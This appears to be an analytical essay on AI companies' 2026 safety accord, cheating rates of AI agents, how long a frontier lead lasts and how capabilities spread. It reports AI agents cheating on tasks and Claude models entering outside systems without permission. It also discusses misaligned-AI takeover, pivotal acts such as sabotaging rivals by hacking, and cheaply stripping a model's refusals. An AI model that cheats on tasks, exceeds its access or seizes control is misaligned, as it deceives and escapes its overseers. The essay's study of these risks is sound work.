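| Internal controls | Monitor abilities and alignment, and keep models from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that staff fix problems | 31 December 2026 |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess the controls independently | Hire by 31 December 2026, with no date for finishing the work |
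| Board committee | Receive the reports and make sure staff fix problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

No law enforces any of this. Trump called the accord "morally binding", and its text leaves open whether Congress should later make it law, allowing only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). The December statement is also noncommittal. The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* quotes the White House as saying that companies "will aim to" have their board committees meet. Each company sets its own minimum standards, so they are hard to fail.

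The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission lead a task force that the administration set up to watch over the companies (Ruberry 2026, *Trump unveils AI task force*). In October the task force told companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). The commission can already act against companies that deceive consumers, so a signatory that lied about having an audit might be in legal trouble, though one that hired an undemanding auditor probably would not be.

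Amodei writes that the accord advocated steps similar to his own across the industry. The steps are similar, but a rival, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote the accord. *How Zuckerberg shaped Trump’s AI industry pledge* (Gold, 2026) reports that he began thinking about the idea at a state dinner for China's president. He then circulated a draft, and Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, gathered support for it, according to *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, and the heads of Microsoft attended the lunch where the others agreed to the accord, but neither company signed.

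Two weeks after Amodei proposed that AI companies hire outside evaluators, a rival persuaded the rest of the industry to do so. A supporter of the race to the top could hardly ask for a better example, but the companies had other reasons to agree. Anthropic had reported four cases of Claude models getting into outside systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had disclosed incidents of their own. Voters were worried, and the companies had good reason to prefer a one-page promise to a law. All six of the 2026 signatories except xAI had also already promised outside testing in the White House commitments of 2023.

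The accord also leaves out the demanding part of Amodei's proposal. It requires an auditor, while he asked for evaluators who have an employee's access and can follow a model through training. Altman has promised that OpenAI will give evaluators this access. If auditors at Meta, Google and xAI also get it without a law requiring it, the case that Anthropic influences its rivals will be much stronger.

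### How the companies compare

Imitation matters only if companies' models become safer. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, published by the security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, measures how often AI agents cheat on tasks across 25 scenarios. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index is broader, with outside experts grading companies on areas such as risk assessment, governance and information sharing. The grades below come from its December 2025 edition, a year before Gray Swan's results, and cover earlier models.

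| Company | Model tested by Gray Swan | Runs with cheating | Safety Index grade, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% | C+ |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% | C+ |
| Google | Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% | C |
| xAI | Grok 4.7 | 50.9% | D |

Anthropic was founded for safety by people who left OpenAI, yet its model cheated about five times as often as OpenAI's. The comparison covers one kind of misbehaviour in 25 scenarios, and it provides little evidence about whether a model would help a terrorist or resist shutdown. A few scenarios that suit one model could also change the rates considerably. Still, cheating is close to the centre of the alignment problem.

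Customers hate cheating too, so OpenAI had a commercial reason to reduce it regardless of what Anthropic did. Cheating rates can also vary widely between models from the same company. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs, nearly eight times the rate of Gemini 4 Neon and more often than Grok. Google did not apply whatever it knew about preventing cheating equally well to both of its models.

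The Safety Index offers slightly better evidence of convergence. Between July and December 2025, OpenAI rose from C to C+ and Google DeepMind from C− to C, while Anthropic stayed at C+. Rivals may have been catching up with a careful leader's practices, but new laws and government pledges that pushed every company to publish more could also explain the change, since the graders rely heavily on what companies disclose. In both editions, no company scored above D for its plans to keep very powerful AI under control, so rivals did not yet have a good example to copy on the danger that motivated Anthropic's founders.

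Reported incidents are a worse way to rank companies, because a company that searches harder will find more of them. A company's explanation of its incidents may be more informative. Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that cases of Claude hacking outsiders were best understood as the result of a misconfiguration, not as evidence of misaligned goals. Anthropic later retreated from that claim, and according to Mowshowitz, Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the letter better.

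Anthropic has made some costly choices that its rivals have not copied. It refuses to sell to companies based in China, and it supports export controls on chips, which Mowshowitz notes OpenAI has stopped supporting. But OpenAI has sometimes looked like the more cautious company. Altman said in September that OpenAI would delay its share offering until it could "make confident safety decisions", according to Basu, whereas Anthropic went public in November. However, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors when it announced the delay.

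xAI is the hardest case for the race to the top. It competes with Anthropic for researchers and customers, it has published a safety framework, and Musk signed the accord. Yet its model cheated in half of Gray Swan's runs. Publishing a framework costs a company very little, while training a model that doesn't cheat takes skilled people, computing power and time that it could spend on catching up.

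## What a lead over rivals can be used for

Some rivals will never copy a careful leader's expensive precautions. The leader's only advantage over them is its lead, which is the time a rival needs to reach the leader's present capability. What a company can do with a lead depends mostly on how long it lasts.

### How long a lead lasts

The length of a lead, measured in time, depends on how fast the rival is moving. Suppose that, at the pace both companies used to keep, a rival would need three months to get to where the leader is today. If AI tools double the rival's pace, it needs six weeks.

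| Who doubles their pace | Time for the rival to reach the leader's present level | Gap three months later, in months of work at the old pace |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 months | 3 |
| Only the rival | 6 weeks | 0 |
| Only the leader | 3 months | 6 |
| Both | 6 weeks | 3 |

In the last row, the leader keeps its advantage in ability but can stop for only half as long before a rival passes it. That row is probably the closest to the situation in 2026. METR estimated that Anthropic's pace had about doubled and attributed most of the increase to AI, which the other companies also have. Anyone who expects one company to pull far ahead is assuming that the third row applies. That would require the leader's best models to speed up only its own research, so the company would have to keep them to itself.

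That may already be happening. Parekh (2026), in *AI: The Labs 'Live in the Future', and Fear It*, relays an Axios report that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their most capable internal models are safe to release, and that some are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the companies do this, public rankings will become less and less reliable as a guide to who is ahead.

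The gaps between released models are tiny. First place on the Artificial Analysis index changed twice in three weeks of autumn 2026, after which Claude Fable 5.2 led Google's newest model by only four points. *AI #195* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra was three points behind Fable and level with it on the ECI, another measure of general capability. The top score rose seven points in those three weeks, so a three-point gap equaled about nine days of progress. Three weeks is too short to give a reliable rate, but even at a fifth of that pace, the gap would be about six weeks.

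### Letting defenders go first

The least demanding use of a lead is to give a dangerous capability first to the people who must defend against it, because the lead only has to last until they finish their repairs. Anthropic tried this in 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. Amodei (2026) wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that it had "scrambled" global cybersecurity, and that such models could disrupt finance, critical infrastructure and national security.

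Anthropic had models of this class in February. In April it announced that it would not release Mythos Preview generally, and gave access through Project Glasswing to companies and open-source groups that maintain widely used software, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. The model found thousands of serious flaws. Maintainers fixed one that had been in the OpenBSD operating system for 27 years, and Mozilla fixed 271 in its Firefox browser. But although the model could find flaws quickly, people still had to check and fix them, and Anthropic said in April that more than 99% of those it had found were still unpatched.

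General release came in June, about four months after Anthropic first had such models. But OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in late April, and the UK AI Security Institute found it roughly as good as Mythos Preview on the institute's hacking tests. Anthropic's lead was therefore about two months, counting from February. Most defenders had only a few weeks after the April announcement before a second company was selling something similar, though OpenAI had its own safeguards against hacking. Amodei's estimate that the delay used up much of a several-month lead looks about right, though it may slightly overstate the lead.

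Thompson (2026) argues in *Anthropic's Safety Superpower* that Anthropic's belief in its own commitment to safety gives it licence to favour its business aggressively. Withholding a model as too dangerous certainly advertises how powerful it is. But whatever the motive, Firefox users got their 271 repairs, and Anthropic gave up several months of general sales.

Software is a favourable case for using a lead, because a patch can reach millions of machines in days. In early December 2026 eight companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, joined the US government in urging a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, encryption designed to withstand quantum computers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #197*, warned that new AI capabilities could have terrifying consequences, especially if American companies' closed models did not have a large lead. But replacing encryption everywhere takes years,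 so a lead of a few months leaves time only for a warning and the most urgent repairs. Amodei expects biological risks to follow the cyber ones, and those would be harder still to address, because vaccines take much longer to make and distribute than software updates.

### Burning a lead on safety

Burning a lead means using it for safety work instead of new capabilities. Karnofsky's *Racing through a minefield* (2022) compares AI development to careful and careless groups crossing a minefield at the same time, where a mine that anyone steps on can hurt everyone. If the careful group rushes, it may set off a mine, but if it moves too slowly, the careless go first. A careful developer in the lead can look for safe ways to build AI, warn others of dangers, keep dangerous findings from people who would misuse them, and use its own AI to defend against badly built systems. This takes time, so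 Karnofsky wanted careful developers to be ahead but also to avoid a race.

How much time a lead would provide is disputed. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts the possibilities by the amount of political will. Strong international cooperation might allow ten years for safety work, and the US government alone might secure one to three years. A leading company acting by itself would have two to nine months, then hand over responsibility to AI systems in a hurried, "janky" way. In the last case, hardly anyone in charge cares about the risk, and a small team inside the company does what it can with limited computing power.

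In *Anthropic, and taking "technical philosophy" more seriously*, Greenblatt also argued with Raemon about a one-year pause. He imagined the pause happening around the point when AI can do all AI research, so his guess that it would halve the risk already includes a great deal of help from AI. If each month cuts the risk by the same proportion, a nine-month lead would reduce it from 40% to about 24%, and a two-month lead would reduce it to about 36%.

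Waiting until late to use up a lead would give researchers the strongest possible assistants and let them study systems much like the ones they fear. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, defends using up a lead on these grounds. He prefers a global pause lasting decades, but wants a backup in case governments never agree to one. His backup also allows for several careful companies pausing together. "SURA" is his name for the opposing view, that a company's only ethical course is to stop unilaterally and raise awareness. He objects that this view leaves no plan for a world in which the others keep racing.

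A joint pause would help because the top three companies are so close to one another, but it would also give each of them a reason to cheat. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* quotes Anthropic on this problem: "whoever continues while others pause could inherit the lead."

*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of draft notes by two researchers, gives more detail on when to stop. The notes assume a responsible company with a lead of 1 to 12 months. By default, the company should keep making its models more capable until they could take over AI research and safety research, then stop increasing their general capabilities. It should spend most of the remaining time making those models trustworthy, then hand over nearly all further work to them, including strategic decisions. It must keep some of the lead in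 reserve, because the models will need time to build safe successors while competitors try to catch up.

The two researchers write in the notes that a takeover by misaligned AI is "arguably the most likely outcome" even if the company follows the plan, and they expect real companies to do something much less reasonable. They also discuss a leader that stops and lets others overtake it, so that it can put all its resources into safety research and give the results to whoever finishes. They think chief executives would almost never accept this, but find it plausible that in hindsight it will look like the obviously moral choice.

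A company also has to recognize when it should pause. One of Raemon's commenters doubts that Anthropic would. If a model inserts a security flaw into a program, testers may be unable to tell sabotage from a mistake, and the commenter complains that the company's scaling policy did not specify what evidence would make it stop. The employees who judge the evidence own shares, and a pause of months or years could put the company out of business. Anthropic's huge contracts for computing power make a long pause even more expensive.

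Anthropic has promised to give up a very small part of its lead. For the first 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research aimed at making future models more capable, though it can still use it for safety research. Amodei wants companies in general to wait 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer almost too inadequate for words. He compares AI development to driving near the Grand Canyon in thick fog at 90 km/h, and Anthropic's offer to slowing down to 85. Even if six more generations of models separate the start of runaway self-improvement from the critical point, as he supposes for the sake of argument, the waits add up to only 84 days.

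The true delay would probably be shorter, because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) applies the rule to a model of AI progress built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. In the model, a 60-day wait delayed superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37. Amodei had hoped that pacing would gain a year or two, three to six times the delay from the 60-day wait.

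CA23 expects Anthropic's lead over its rivals to be under a month. If so, a rule that delays the company by 37 days could use up the whole lead unless rivals adopt the rule too, even though 37 days is very little time for humanity and Häggström thinks the rule is hardly worth mentioning.

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small would take many years of slowing down, and that the US lead over China is nowhere near that long. He wants American companies to pause as soon as possible, to buy time and to convince China that the offer of a deal is serious. If China kept racing, they would resume as slowly as they could without losing. Lifland sees a lead chiefly as something to bargain with. His disagreement with Greenblatt is partly about the goal, since a year is long enough to do useful work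 if the aim is to cut the risk from 40% to 20%, but probably not if the aim is a fraction of 1%.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the coalition plan

Bostrom uses "decisive strategic advantage" to mean enough superiority to dominate the world completely. The lead a company would need to gain one depends on how long AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If this transition takes days or weeks, a project a month ahead may finish it before any other project starts. If it takes many years, several projects will probably go through it at the same time, and a month's lead will make almost no difference. Bostrom thought either outcome was possible if the transition took between a few months and a few years.

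An ordinary technological lead falls well short of this. The United States had atomic bombs for four years before the Soviet Union tested one, but it did not dominate the world or stop the Soviet test, because it had few bombs and was unwilling to start another war. A company with superintelligence might not face a similar shortage for long, but people would still have to decide to use what they had.

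The best-known proposal for using a lead this way is Amodei's 2024 plan, which *The Hopium Wars* quotes at length. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in powerful AI, "even just a temporary one", by scaling up quickly, securing its supply chain, and keeping chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. More countries would join for a share of the benefits, until the remaining adversaries were better off accepting the same bargain than competing with a militarily superior coalition. Amodei compared the offer to Atoms for Peace, the American programme of the 1950s that shared civilian nuclear technology. He hoped for an "eternal 1991", in which democracies would permanently hold the position they had when the Soviet Union collapsed.

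Amodei did not say how long the temporary advantage would have to last. Military superiority takes factories as well as software. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he expects powerful AI to work at 10 to 100 times human speed but concedes that the physical world may slow it down. A few months might be enough to gain an advantage in hacking. Building a fleet of drones and persuading a nuclear power that it can never catch up would presumably take years, and a nuclear power that saw this happening might act before the work was finished.

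Scaling quickly and chip controls both lengthen a lead, but they have opposite effects on safety. Scaling quickly hurries everyone, which Tegmark attacks as a suicide race, while chip controls slow the follower. If the controls halve a rival's pace, a three-month lead becomes a six-month one without the leader going any faster. By November 2026 Amodei was arguing for chip controls together with limits on speed at home, and for cooperation with China on safety. This keeps the safer part of the plan, though China may not want to cooperate with a country that is trying to hold it back.

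### Pivotal acts

A pivotal act is a single action by the first holder of powerful AI that stops anyone else from building dangerous AI. Yudkowsky's usual example, which he offers as a placeholder and doesn't recommend, is building a system that destroys all the world's AI chips. A pivotal act is a narrower aim than world domination, because the holder needs to prevail only once, on one matter. Rivals may not be reassured, since a company that could destroy everyone's chips could probably do much more.

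The lead needed can't be given as a fixed number of months. The leader has to build a system capable of the act, align it well enough to be trusted with it, and complete the act before a rival gets a similar system. If rivals are a month behind, all three steps have to fit into that month.

The AI researcher Andrew Critch argued in 2022 that even intending to use a lead this way is harmful. In his view, other groups that learn of the plan will expect an attack, so they will hurry, hide their work, or try to stop the planner first. The plan also damages judgement inside the company. People who expect to impose a decision on the whole world get used to treating outsiders as obstacles, and they have little reason to trust one another about who will give the order. In his follow-up, *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, Critch proposes that many people and institutions bring about the change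 through many smaller acts. This takes more coordination, but he thinks it may be more feasible and involve less extreme risks.

His point about rivals fits the race model of Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. When everyone's capability is public, a leader whose capability is 0.3 ahead runs a 40% risk of disaster if enmity is 0.5. If news of a planned pivotal act raises enmity to its maximum of 1, the risk rises to 70% before anyone carries out the act.

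Yudkowsky's main reply is that respectable people won't discuss any act big enough to work, and he said this is also true of one of Critch's own examples, a worldwide "AI immune system". A commenter on Critch's follow-up suspected that nobody in the argument, including Critch, could name a strategy that would end the danger and that respectable people would discuss. Some readers argued that talk of pivotal acts narrows people's attention to sudden, forceful moves, while others thought making the subject taboo would be worse.

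The commenter's challenge was good in 2022. It is weaker now that the head of a leading AI company is asking for an agreement with China and legal limits on how fast AI is developed, ideas few respectable people would have discussed then. Neither exists yet, and an agreement that some countries ignore wouldn't end the danger.

The AI2040 notes list four ways in which the leader, or the AI systems it has handed control to, might deal with competitors. The leader could find an alignment method that takes little extra time or money and give it to everyone, get so far ahead that competitors no longer matter, get governments to restrict them, or sabotage them by hacking and other means. The first option is by far the most attractive, but it works only if the method adds so little time and expense that companies in a hurry will use it.

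### An outsider's reading of Anthropic's plan

In an essay posted on LessWrong on 29 November 2026, CA23 thinks Anthropic intends to do several of these things in sequence. It would use up its lead, then finish the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly builds better AI, and then gamble on a pivotal act. CA23 infers this plan from the company's behaviour, and Anthropic has never stated it.

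CA23 calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but first makes the best case for it. It argues that lasting safety from AI is very hard to achieve and that few other plans cover the whole path to it. If the risk of misalignment is negligible, it says, the strategy might even be the best one. It also suggests that Anthropic could have a reason to want power for itself, because people today are not especially moral. CA23 credits the company with influencing policy and its competitors, and with making models that are "obviously" less misaligned in everyday ways than OpenAI's.

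These points vary in strength. The last became doubtful within days, when Gray Swan published its cheating rates. The argument from negligible risk is sound but odd for Anthropic to rely on, since a company that thought misalignment negligible would have no reason to use up a lead. And a complete plan is better than a vague one only if its steps can work.

CA23's first objection is that Anthropic could slow down only briefly before losing so short a lead. By Greenblatt's estimate of how much a year's lead reduces risk, a month's lead would lower a 40% risk to about 38%. He also expected Anthropic to have little or no lead, and concluded that choosing when to pause would matter less for the company than choosing the right safety research beforehand.

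The problem is worse because CA23 expects Anthropic to stop only at the most capable models it can still control. The AI2040 notes recommend stopping, by default, at the least capable models that could take over the research, and reserve the most capable controllable ones mainly for companies that never intend to hand over to AI. A company that heads for the upper limit is relying on its control methods just as they are about to fail. Anthropic also has to fit both the safety work and the pivotal act into the same month, so each week it spends checking its AI leaves one week less to use it.

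## How frontier capabilities spread, and how fast

Rivals rarely catch up with a leading AI company entirely by their own efforts. Diffusion, the spread of a capability from its first developer to other developers and users, happens through at least seven channels. A leading company can do a lot to limit some of them but almost nothing to limit others.

| Channel | What the follower gains | What the leading company can do |
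|---|---|---|
| Published research | An idea, and evidence that it works | Publish less |
| Staff who change companies | Unwritten know-how | Pay people to stay, and limit what each of them sees |
| Independent discovery | At most, the news that something is possible | Almost nothing |
| Distillation | Examples of the leader's skills | Screen customers, or not sell the model |
| Theft of weights | The whole model | Guard it better |
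| Open-weight release | A whole model, usually a competitor's | Keep its own weights closed |
| Falling costs | Yesterday's capability at a lower price | Keep its own efficiency gains secret |

### Ideas and the people who carry them

Most experiments on the way to a frontier model fail, and a paper about what worked spares other companies many of those failures. A leader can stop publishing, as Anthropic did with most of its capabilities research, but competitors can still learn from its products. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. OpenAI kept the details of its training secret, but the release showed that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later. It rivalled o1 at a thirtieth of the cost, according to an analysis listed in *Open-weight models*, a page by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends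 in AI. DeepSeek also published its method, which every other developer could read.

Employees who change companies take knowledge that papers leave out, such as which shortcuts ruin a training run. Anthropic began when a group of researchers left OpenAI and took their experience with them. California, where both companies are based, doesn't enforce most contracts that forbid people to join a competitor, but employees who take documents can be prosecuted. In 2024 the US Justice Department indicted a former Google engineer for stealing AI trade secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). A company can limit what each employee sees, but researchers work more slowly when they can't see one another's results.

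AI companies can reach the same capability independently, without a leak. According to the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), Anthropic released a proof that VP ≠ VNP on 23 November 2026, and OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. The problem, an algebraic relative of the question whether P equals NP, had been open since the late 1970s. It concerns two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. Their formulas are the same, except that the determinant subtracts half of the terms and the permanent adds them all. Computers can find the determinant of a large grid quickly, but the new proofs establish that no comparably short series of additions and multiplications gives the permanent.

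The timing doesn't prove that the two companies worked in complete ignorance of each other. OpenAI may have had its proof ready and published it when Anthropic did, and a rumour that the problem had become solvable would have helped either of them. But their staff, chips and methods were so similar that it is hard to believe either needed the other's model, so neither could have stopped the other by keeping its work secret.

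### Distillation

Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Good examples of a difficult skill are expensive to produce, but a stronger model can supply them. A developer that is behind pays for an answer once and can train on it many times. Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents for AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026) and found that the practice had moved from academic experiments into ordinary industrial use. In 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University used about 5,000 answers from o1 to improve an Alibaba model. They warned that too much distillation could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs.

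In an advisory on 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The advisory lists which models each company targeted, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reports that the agencies believe the companies have extracted billions of tokens (fragments of text) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. CyberScoop quotes the agencies as calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

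Chinese officials had already answered the charge in July, at a meeting with American officials in Chengdu. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting where it amounted to theft of intellectual property, but they made no concrete commitments. Distillation is indeed standard. It is not illegal, and developers everywhere use it to make small, cheap models from large ones. The American complaint is about permission and scale. OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing systems. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, cites federal findings that Chinese developers used fraudulent accounts and proxy networks to get around such limits.

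Sources disagree about how much of China's progress is due to distillation. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers called it only one factor, alongside better engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, scored 148 on Epoch AI's index of general capability, and OpenAI's GPT-5, released almost six months earlier, scored 150. The difference is within the margin of error, yet Kimi K2.5 apparently took about an eleventh of the training compute. Epoch AI estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year, which accounts for a factor of about 2.3 over those months and leaves a factor of nearly five unexplained. Distillation could explain much of the remainder,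 but so could unusually good engineering, training aimed at the tests, or errors in the compute figures. Epoch AI labels its compute figure for GPT-5 speculative.

Chinese models' uneven abilities are another clue to how capabilities spread. Shen (2026), *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, reports that in July 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 32.2% on a test of hacking ability on which the top American models averaged 76.2%. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* treats the result as support for the distillation charge. This makes some sense, because American companies' filters block many hacking requests, so a model trained on their models' answers would have had fewer examples of hacking to learn from. But the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, pointed out that the result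 came from a single test of 41 tasks. Within three months, Moonshot's next model did much better at hacking.

Prominent American developers also build products on Chinese open models, according to Hsiao (2026) in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models*.

A leading company can watch for suspicious accounts and close them, but with millions of users it can't easily tell a competitor's questions from a customer's. The only complete defence is not to sell the model. Distillation therefore puts the leader's revenue in conflict with its lead, because selling its best model more widely gives its followers more material to train on.

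### Stolen weights, open weights and falling costs

Someone who steals a model's weights gets all its capabilities at once. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro has 3 trillion parameters, so at one byte each its weights would take up 3 terabytes and fit on an ordinary external hard drive. A thief would still need chips to run the model and wouldn't know how to build its successor, but the leader would immediately lose its advantage over that thief. In written testimony to Congress in April 2026, Yusuf Mahmood described a state-backed Chinese campaign to steal American AI technology, including trade secrets and hardware. Outsiders can hardly measure the theft of weights, because a government that had stolen a model would have strong reasons to hide it. Preventing theft is largely up to the leader, which can spend more on security.

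An open-weight release legally gives away a whole model. A leader can keep its own weights closed, but one competitor can make a similar capability available to everyone. China's State Council has directed the building of an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", and the House chairmen write that leading Chinese developers sustain heavy losses with help from state funds and subsidised computing. Developers short of chips also have a practical reason to release weights, since people who download a model run it on their own machines.

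The developer's safeguards don't last long after release. According to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the House report cites a test in which someone cut a Z.ai model's refusal rate from roughly 95% to 3–6% for an estimated $4,400.

Even if every company kept its weights and papers secret, the price of a given capability would still fall because of better chips, better algorithms and competition between sellers. *The Price of Progress* (Thompson, 2025) used price records from two testing groups and found that the cost of running a model at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, a task that costs $100 today would cost $10 to $20 in a year and $1 to $4 in two.

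Training also gets cheaper. If compute needs fall sixfold each year, the rate Epoch AI gives, a model that took $100 million of compute to train would take about $17 million a year later, $2.8 million after two years and less than $500,000 after three. This assumes that the newcomer knows the better methods, so a leader can slow the decline in followers' costs a little by keeping its own methods secret. The leader also benefits from the same savings and spends them on a more capable model. Falling costs let followers eventually reach any particular level of capability, but don't by themselves bring them closer to the leader.

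### How far behind the open-weight models are

Testers usually measure the gap between open and closed models by finding an older closed model that performs about as well as the best open one, then counting the months between their releases. The main estimates come from Epoch AI, CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the British government's testing body.

| Tester | Date | What it tested | Lag behind closed models |
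|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | October 2025 | General capability, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| CAISI | April 2026 | General capability of DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI | May 2026 | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.2 | 4–7 months |
| Epoch AI | September 2026 | Reasoning about photos of furniture assembly | About 7 months |
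| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Hacking ability of GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |

Epoch AI's estimate of a four-month lag uses a rule that is generous to open-weight models. For every day from 1 January to 28 May 2026, its researchers took the best open-weight model and found the latest date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To judge significance, they recalculated the scores many times from random resamples of the test results, and counted the open model as level if it came out ahead in at least 5% of them. When they required the open model's score to be higher, the average lag rose to six months.

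Because this is an average over days, it includes the time between releases. Suppose an open model matches the closed models of three months earlier when it launches, and the next open model comes out two months later. Between the two releases, the lag grows from three months to five, averaging four. A company that says it is "three months behind" on launch day may therefore be describing the same situation as a tester who measures an average lag of four months.

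In December 2026 the strongest open-weight model is Kimi K3.1 Pro. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reported its launch in October, with the weights to follow on 4 November. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published on 8 December, found that it performed about as well as a closed Anthropic model from June on three new tests that simulate attacks on computer networks. Neither model completed the hardest test. This puts the open-weight model about five months behind, and AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July, when it was already narrower than the 6 to 10 months of 2025.

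Kimi looks further behind on general ability. EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026) reports that it matched an unnamed closed American model within 93 days but trails the top closed models by 11 or 12 points on Artificial Analysis's index. That gap is consistent with the leading models' scores in late October. It has since grown to 19 points, because Kimi scored 46 at launch and Claude Fable 5.2 later scored 65.

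Companies outside China also release open weights. Amazon released Ergo on 1 December as an American alternative to the Chinese models. The Rundown AI's *Amazon's Ergo targets fast, cheap AI with open weights* (2026) reports that Ergo passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test at a tenth of the cost of Claude Opus 5.5, which passed 85%. It also reports that Kimi beat Ergo on two coding tests. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October.

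Few people can run models of that size at home. In its newest estimate for consumer hardware, published in August 2025 and preserved by the Longterm Wiki, Epoch AI found that one gaming card costing under $2,500 could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. Epoch AI warned that the lag in real use might be somewhat longer, because developers of small models are more likely to train them for particular tests.

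### Why the measured lag can mislead

These estimates can be too low. Developers can tune a model to do well on public tests, whose questions anyone can study, and Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private ones. *How far behind are open models*, a comparison on the LessWrong forum, found that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's four months gives eight, which matches CAISI's figure for DeepSeek, though a different choice of tests could explain the match. Testers also can't count unreleased closed models. If a company uses a model internally for three months before selling it, a follower that appears four months behind is actually seven months behind.

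Other errors make open models look worse than they are. Testers often pay outside companies to run Chinese models so that the test questions stay private, and some of these companies run the models badly. A result based on one test can also exaggerate a weakness, as the July test of Kimi K3 may have done. A model's lag also varies by skill. CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, was similar in overall ability to a closed model from December, a lag of about six months. In hacking, a skill that governments particularly fear, it was similar to a closed model from February, a lag of about four months.

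The House chairmen write that people can no longer assume Chinese models are six months behind in areas such as cybersecurity. They cite an American developer's September report that Z.ai's newest open model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release five months earlier. But five months is close to six, and the lag was actually seven months, because Anthropic had models of that class in February. The chairmen's worry is still justified, because a model six months behind can now do much more. In October, Epoch AI researchers reported that GLM-5.3 had turned published Firefox security fixes into working attacks before users received the updates, for roughly $1,000 per attack.

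### Who uses the models that lag behind

Many customers don't need the best model. The House report, which the two committees' Republican chairmen published on 20 November 2026 after a seven-month investigation, examines three American companies that use Chinese models. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen on servers in the United States. One version handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash has deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's, and this became public only after an independent developer identified it.

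Airbnb and DoorDash had paid nothing to any Chinese developer, so sales figures are a poor measure of how far these models have spread. Bot Mutiny reports the committees' figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads over a year on the leading site for open models. Downloads are a poor measure of use too, since a downloaded copy might serve millions of people or never run. DoorDash's count of 25 model families is also less impressive than it sounds, because it includes any family that had cost the company at least $5,000 to run. DoorDash could replace most of them almost immediately, though one would take up to six months.

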